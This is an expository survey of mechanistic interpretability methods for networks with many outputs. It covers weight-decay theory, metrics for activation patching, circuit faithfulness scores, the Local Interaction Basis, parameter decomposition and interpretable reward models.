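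If the network also has a second output that must return 0, 1, 1 and 2, that output has slopes of 1, 0 and 1, so it needs kinks at 1 and 2. If both outputs have their kinks there, each neuron produces a slope change of size 1 in both outputs, and the total penalty is 2√2, or about 2.83. If the first output keeps its single kink at 1.5, the penalty rises to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The solution with the lowest penalty is now unique, and the first output has to be 0.5 at the input 1.5, where a scalar network could have returned 0.

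According to the theorem, connecting the points is always an optimal solution. Other optimal solutions exist only if the vectors of slope changes at two neighbouring points are nonzero and point in exactly the same direction. With one output, the two changes only need to have the same sign, which is common. With two or more outputs, the vectors almost never align if the targets are drawn from a continuous distribution. The joint solution may also use more neurons for an output than that output would need by itself. In the example, the first output could be fitted with one kink by itself but has two in the joint solution.

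For networks with several inputs, Nakhleh and colleagues have approximate results for large numbers of outputs. The penalty for adding a weight to a neuron depends on the neuron's other output weights. Suppose those weights form a vector of length S. Adding a small weight v into one more output raises the penalty by √(S² + v²) − S, or about v²/(2S). If S is 10 and v is 1, the increase is 0.05, compared with 1 for a new neuron. In a network with one output, the penalty is |v|, which drives many weights to exactly zero. With many outputs, the penalty on each weight is closer to v², which spreads small weights over many neurons. A toy model with one output trained with weight decay may therefore use fewer neurons per output than a network with many outputs would.

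### Learning two tasks together

In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) used the same penalty to predict when training on a second task helps with the first. Their network had one output for a main task with few training examples and another for an auxiliary task with 1,024. They compared training on both tasks together with training on the main task alone, and with pretraining on the auxiliary task and then finetuning on the main one.

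The targets came from small networks with known features. When the main and auxiliary tasks used the same six features, joint training did better than training on the main task alone. It also did better when the tasks shared only some features, and the network learned the main task's new features too. But when the two tasks' features had a cosine similarity of 0.9, joint training helped only when there were very few main-task examples. A hidden neuron has one list of input weights for all its outputs, so two similar features need two neurons. Finetuning, which can turn the old neuron towards the new feature, helped in this case.

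Joint training also didn't help when the main task needed only a few of the six auxiliary features. Once a neuron has large weights for the auxiliary task, using it for the main task increases the penalty only slightly, so the penalty does little to prevent the network from using all six.

The theory behind these predictions assumes explicit weight decay. Lippl and Lindsey use weight decay to approximate gradient descent starting from small weights, and say that deriving the theory directly for several outputs is much harder. The approximation is better supported for classifiers. Earlier work on ReLU and similar networks shows that, even without weight decay, long training with cross-entropy moves towards stationary points of a problem that minimizes the size of the weights.

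Their experiments on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had mixed results. The main task was to tell two randomly chosen classes apart, and the auxiliary task was to classify the other 98. In an 18-layer convolutional network, joint training needed fewer main-task examples than separate training. In a vision transformer, joint training had no similar benefit, but pretraining and finetuning did.

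## How methods for large models reduce many outputs to one number

Researchers who study large language models usually ask about one behaviour, such as why a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and measure it with a single number computed from the logits rather than examining every logit. TRAK's margin is such a number, and so is the activation along one output direction of a bilinear layer. The function under study then has one output, even though the network has tens of thousands. A result that holds for every smooth scalar function therefore applies to the large model too, but its relevance depends on how much of the behaviour the number captures.

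### Four output metrics on three tokens

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "the", and the model gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A researcher changes something inside the model and wants to know how this affects the answer "Paris". The table shows four common output metrics for six possible changes. The logit difference is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The KL divergence is Σ p log(p/q), where p is a token's original probability and q its new one.

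| Change in the logits | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three rise by 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris" and "Rome" rise by 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.04 | 0.03 |
| "the" rises by 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| "Rome" and "the" swap logits | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| "Rome" falls by 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.12 | 0.08 |
| "Paris" falls by 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.19 | 0.08 |

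The logit of "Paris" rises in the first row although the predictions stay the same. It also doesn't move when a change affects only the other tokens. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) avoids this problem on questions with four options by comparing the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four. A component can support the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, and the correct answer's logit alone would not show that.

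The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, as *Distilled Circuits* (2025) points out. A difference of 1 means that "Paris" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Rome". This is still true in the third row, where "the" becomes as likely as "Paris". The logit difference is unaffected by equal changes in both logits and, unlike TRAK's margin, by changes in other tokens' logits.

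The probability of "Paris" doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. It also changes little with the "Paris" logit when it is near 0 or 1. Raising that logit by 1 while the others stay fixed increases a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.001 only to about 0.003.

The KL divergence responds to any change in the distribution, but it doesn't show whether the change made the answer more likely. The last two rows have the same value, although "Paris" becomes more likely in one and less likely in the other. Rare tokens can also account for most of the KL divergence. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to one in ten billion and the other probabilities rise in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.17, although only 0.01 of the probability has moved. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a related problem. Its KL-based scores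 became unstable when reinforcement learning had pushed the probabilities of a model's answers close to 1, so the paper relies mainly on gradients in such cases.

All four metrics apply to a single token position, but many answers are longer than one token. When a country name spans several tokens, *Beyond Patching* (2026) follows the original tasks and uses only the first. If "United States" and "United Kingdom" both begin with the token "United", their logit difference is therefore always zero.

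### What activation patching finds under each metric

Researchers use activation patching to locate the parts of a model that matter for a behaviour. They run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and repeat that run with one component's activation replaced with its activation from the clean run. If this brings back the answer "Paris", the component probably carries relevant information.

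Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the results depend on the metric and on the method of corruption. One task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted the subject either by swapping it for a similar one or by adding random noise to its embedding. Then they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time (the layers of ordinary neurons) and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. The table gives the ratio of the first to the second:

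| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Earlier research used noise, with probability as the metric, and concluded that the model processes facts at the subject's last token. With noise and the logit difference instead, the middle tokens have the larger total effect. The metrics disagree, and nobody can tell which is right because there is no independent evidence of where the model recalls these facts.

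The other main task was indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The input is a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the model should continue it with "Mary". Attention heads move information between positions in a text. Earlier researchers had found a set of heads that perform the task, including two negative heads that lower the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

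With swapped names, the logit difference detected seven of the 13 heads in the main classes, and the probability metric detected six, missing one of the two negative heads. The corrupted prompt had already reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count, and this one lowered it by 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the probability metric missed both negative heads, while the logit difference still detected them.

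On this task, the choice between the two metrics changed the conclusions about one or two heads but not the whole explanation. Zhang and Nanda still recommend the logit difference, partly because it excludes heads that raise the logits of all names equally and so don't help the model choose between John and Mary. This is an advantage only when studying which name the model chooses, because such heads would help explain why the model predicts a name at all. Zhang and Nanda also consider KL divergence reasonable. Their experiments cover models with up to 6 billion parameters.

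### Circuits that pass one test and fail another

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly performs a task by itself. To test one, researchers ablate the rest of the model, which means removing its contribution or replacing it with activations from another input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures the circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

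where m is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If the whole model has a logit difference of 4, the ablated model 0 and the circuit 5, then f is 1.25. The circuit prefers the correct answer more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain.

Whether this counts as a success depends on the purpose, so *MIB* has two scores. Both are computed from circuits of ten sizes, containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections. The first is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so a value of 1.25 raises it. The second is the area between the curve and f = 1, so the same value counts as an error of 0.25. On IOI, random circuits had an error of about 0.7 in four models, and the best method for each model reduced it to 0.03 or less. The circuits found by these methods reproduce the model's preference between two answers but may not reproduce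 its other predictions. For instance, in the three-token example, raising the logit of "the" by 2 would leave f at 1.

*MIB* acknowledges that no metric is perfect and that the choice of metric defines the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) kept both scores for a competition. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to the second score because it penalises methods that correctly identify components with a negative effect, although *MIB* intended the score to reward finding them. These components belong in a complete account of the model, but if a small circuit includes a negative component without the positive ones it offsets, f falls well below 1.

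Later studies report several metrics for the same ablation. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes two cases, one for IOI and one for a task that requires choosing a larger number, in which ablating a circuit shrank the logit difference but hardly changed the accuracy of the model's first choice. If accuracy had been the only metric, the circuit would have seemed to do nothing.

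In a model with a billion parameters, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found an even larger gap between the effects on the loss and on the logit. Ablating one group of heads raised the cross-entropy loss by 1.95 standard deviations relative to control ablations, but lowered the mean logit of the correct token by 52.5 standard deviations. The paper attributes the small effect on the loss to averaging and recommends the logit as the main indicator. However, the same pattern would appear if the ablation lowered many logits together, which changes the predictions little. Measuring a logit difference or the full output distribution would help separate these explanations.

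A circuit can also match a model's accuracy without matching its predictions. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models further so that each behaviour depended on a smaller circuit, and tested 96 of the resulting circuits. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits had a median accuracy of 0.777, compared with 0.764 for the original model. The same task had the highest median KL divergence, 0.254, compared with 0.048 for IOI. The comparison is imperfect because the KL divergence is relative to the further-trained model and the accuracy to the original. The paper suggests that ablation can remove pathways that favour wrong answers, which would also explain values of f above 1.

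The metric can also determine how large an explanation has to be. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on sentences from Wikipedia. For each input, they started at the final prediction and added the connections that carried the largest activations, one at a time. About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token. With about 1%, the partial network recovered 40% to 60% of the model's probability mass, and recovering more required roughly ten times as many connections.

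Kervadec and colleagues measured the overall error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, because rare tokens can dominate the KL divergence but not total variation. They added connections in the same order whatever the metric, so the comparison isolates the effect of requiring more of the output to match. The percentages are probably too high, because finding the smallest sufficient network is impractical and the size of an activation is only a rough guide to its importance.

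The choice of metric can make little difference to the accuracy of attribution patching, which saves time by using gradients to estimate the effect of patching instead of performing every patch. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), the estimate's relative error was about 41% for probability, log probability and cross-entropy, and 39% for the logit difference. The first three are all functions of the probability of the same token, so their agreement is unsurprising. Similar errors do not show that the logit difference and probability assign the same importance to each component.

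### Several outputs in one graph

A researcher can also keep several outputs separate. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate those layers using features that are easier to interpret. They drew an attribution graph for each prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens, and its edges show how strongly one node directly affects another. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes these direct effects on each output logit in the graph, along with the effects of error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

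Suppose one feature adds 1 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome", and another adds 1 only to "Paris". A graph with both tokens shows two edges from the first feature and one from the second. The first feature's effect on the logit difference is 0 and the second's is 1. One can calculate these values from the graph by subtracting each feature's effect on "Rome" from its effect on "Paris", but one cannot recover the individual effects from the difference alone.

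The graph still covers only the tokens that have a node. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on LessWrong, generates each graph from a prompt and one selected logit. If that logit is for "Paris", the graph can't show whether a feature favours "Paris" or raises every logit equally.

### From basins to the Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq's research extended the one-output example of 2022 to real networks in a different way. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape*, he and his colleagues measured changes in behaviour by adding up the squared changes of all the outputs. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) then turned this theory into a practical method for finding features. It describes each layer's activations in new coordinates, chosen so that a direction matters only if it affects the next layer and so that features in neighbouring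 layers have few strong connections.

They first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They drop directions with almost no variation and rescale the others to equal variance. Then they compute the derivative of every feature in the next layer with respect to every direction in the current one, for every input. These derivatives form a tensor with three indices, much as Bushnaq had predicted for vector outputs in 2022. But they flatten it into a matrix with one row for each pair of an input and a next-layer feature. The new directions are the eigenvectors of

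Σₓ Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(x) ∇fᵢ(x)ᵀ

where fᵢ is feature i of the next layer and the gradient is with respect to the current layer's activations. This is the formula for stacked outputs under squared error, with activations in place of parameters. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards, scaling each new feature by its effect on the layer after it.

Stacking lets the method handle any number of outputs, but does not guarantee the best coordinates. For a single input, the singular value decomposition gives the sparsest possible connections between two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not proved the same for the flattened matrix of a whole dataset, and call their choice a guess.

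They compared the method with PCA alone on two toy tasks and two language models. The first task was adding two numbers modulo 113, which has 113 possible answers. In the middle layers of five small transformers, PCA produced about 14 features in total that seemed irrelevant to the output, and the new method produced three. The new method's features needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five transformers, but across the MLP layer in only three. Individual features were not clearly easier to interpret.

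The results were better for small fully connected networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The new coordinates needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of every network. In each layer, a single direction in these coordinates also captured most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, which PCA spread over several directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the value along this direction to its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This used the true labels, so it confirms what the direction represents but doesn't provide a way to improve the classifier.

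GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, a language model with a million parameters, gave weaker results. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but randomly selected others were mostly hard to interpret, as with PCA. Either set of coordinates allowed 80% to 95% of the connections in GPT-2 small to be removed without raising the loss by more than 0.1. The new method sometimes allowed slightly more, though the results were noisy.

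Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed on language models because it allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, which rules out superposition. The number of outputs is a less likely explanation. Both language models use GPT-2's tokenizer and so have the same vocabulary, yet the method gave consistently sparser connections than PCA in the attention and MLP layers of the smaller one, though that model also had more data for computing the coordinates. Most of the gradients are with respect to the next layer's features, not the logits. In the modular-addition transformers, the analysed layers stop just before the logits.

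The tests also used different output metrics. For modular addition, Bushnaq and colleagues removed connections until accuracy fell below 99.9%, and for CIFAR-10 until it fell by 0.1 percentage points. For language models they used cross-entropy, which depends on the probability of the correct token even when another token has the highest logit. The number of connections a network needs is therefore not directly comparable between the toy tasks and the language models, but the comparisons with PCA use the same metric within each task.

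### Decomposing parameters while preserving every output

In 2025, the paper by Braun, Bushnaq and their colleagues that introduced the compressed-computation network also introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's parameters, rather than its activations, into components. The components add up to the original parameters, and as few as possible are necessary for any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called APD impractical because of its computational cost and its sensitivity to training settings. Their replacement, SPD, randomly weakens components that are supposed to be unnecessary for an input and checks whether the output stays the same.

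A third version chooses the ablations adversarially, to change the output as much as possible. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on a language model with 67 million parameters and 50,277 output tokens. They split 24 weight matrices into simple parts, each the product of two vectors. About 10,000 of these parts remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text.

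The method compares the probabilities of all tokens before and after an ablation and reduces the comparison to one number, the KL divergence, a measure Bushnaq and his colleagues had suggested in 2024. The original model's predictions are the target, so a component counts as necessary if removing it changes any substantial part of the distribution, even if the correct token is still the most likely.

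How well the decomposition appears to work depends on the measure. The original model's cross-entropy loss was 2.71, and the decomposed versions had losses between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on which parts were ablated. The original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after only 8% of its training computation. The KL divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to find a damaging ablation, and 25 when it had 160.

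Bushnaq and colleagues return to a single output when they explain a particular prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the parts needed to keep the cross-entropy on "her" low, ignoring the rest of the distribution. The search produced a graph of 150 parts with adversarial ablations, and one of six parts without any random or adversarial ablations. Both searches used the same one-token loss, so the difference comes from the ablations, not the metric. The six-part graph gave "her" a probability of 0.895 by itself, but less than 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

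However, the one-token loss also rewards a graph for giving the target token a higher probability than the original model does. With random ablation, the 150-part graph gave "her" a probability of 0.999, which lowers the cross-entropy from 0.53 to 0.001 and so counts as an improvement in the search. But the KL divergence from the original model's prediction is then at least 2.2, however the graph divides the remaining probability among other tokens, so by that measure the graph reproduces the prediction poorly.

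In the same example, one of the two main pathways in the graph carries information about gender from "princess", and the other appears to detect the verb "lost" and make pronouns more likely. The loss on "her" includes both pathways, but the difference between the logits of "her" and "his" would capture the first and miss the second to the extent that it raises both logits equally.

### Networks whose output is one number

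Some large networks have a single output. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which developers use to train a language model towards responses that people prefer. Its final layer, called a value head, computes the score from the last activations. Networks trained by reinforcement learning often have both a value head, which estimates future reward, and many outputs for possible actions.

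*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) makes it easy to trace such a score to its causes. The method inserts a sparse autoencoder at one layer of a language model, discards the later layers, and uses human preferences to train a new value head on the autoencoder's features. The reward is a weighted sum of feature activations. For example, a feature with activation 2 and weight 0.3 contributes 0.6, and one with activation 0.5 and weight −0.4 contributes −0.2. If no other features are active, the reward is 0.4. This attribution is exact, but it explains a reward model redesigned to allow it rather than an existing one.

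*SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a trained reward model. It records feature activations on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a safety dataset, and labels features as safety-related if they receive the highest relevance rating. Because the reward model has a single output, nobody has to choose between tokens. Its hidden layers still have many dimensions, though, so finding interpretable features in them is as necessary as in a language model.

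Even with reward models, which give each response a single score, researchers often study the difference between two scores. The usual training loss depends on how much higher the preferred response scores than the rejected one, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. A feature that raises both scores equally therefore changes both rewards but not the preference between the responses.
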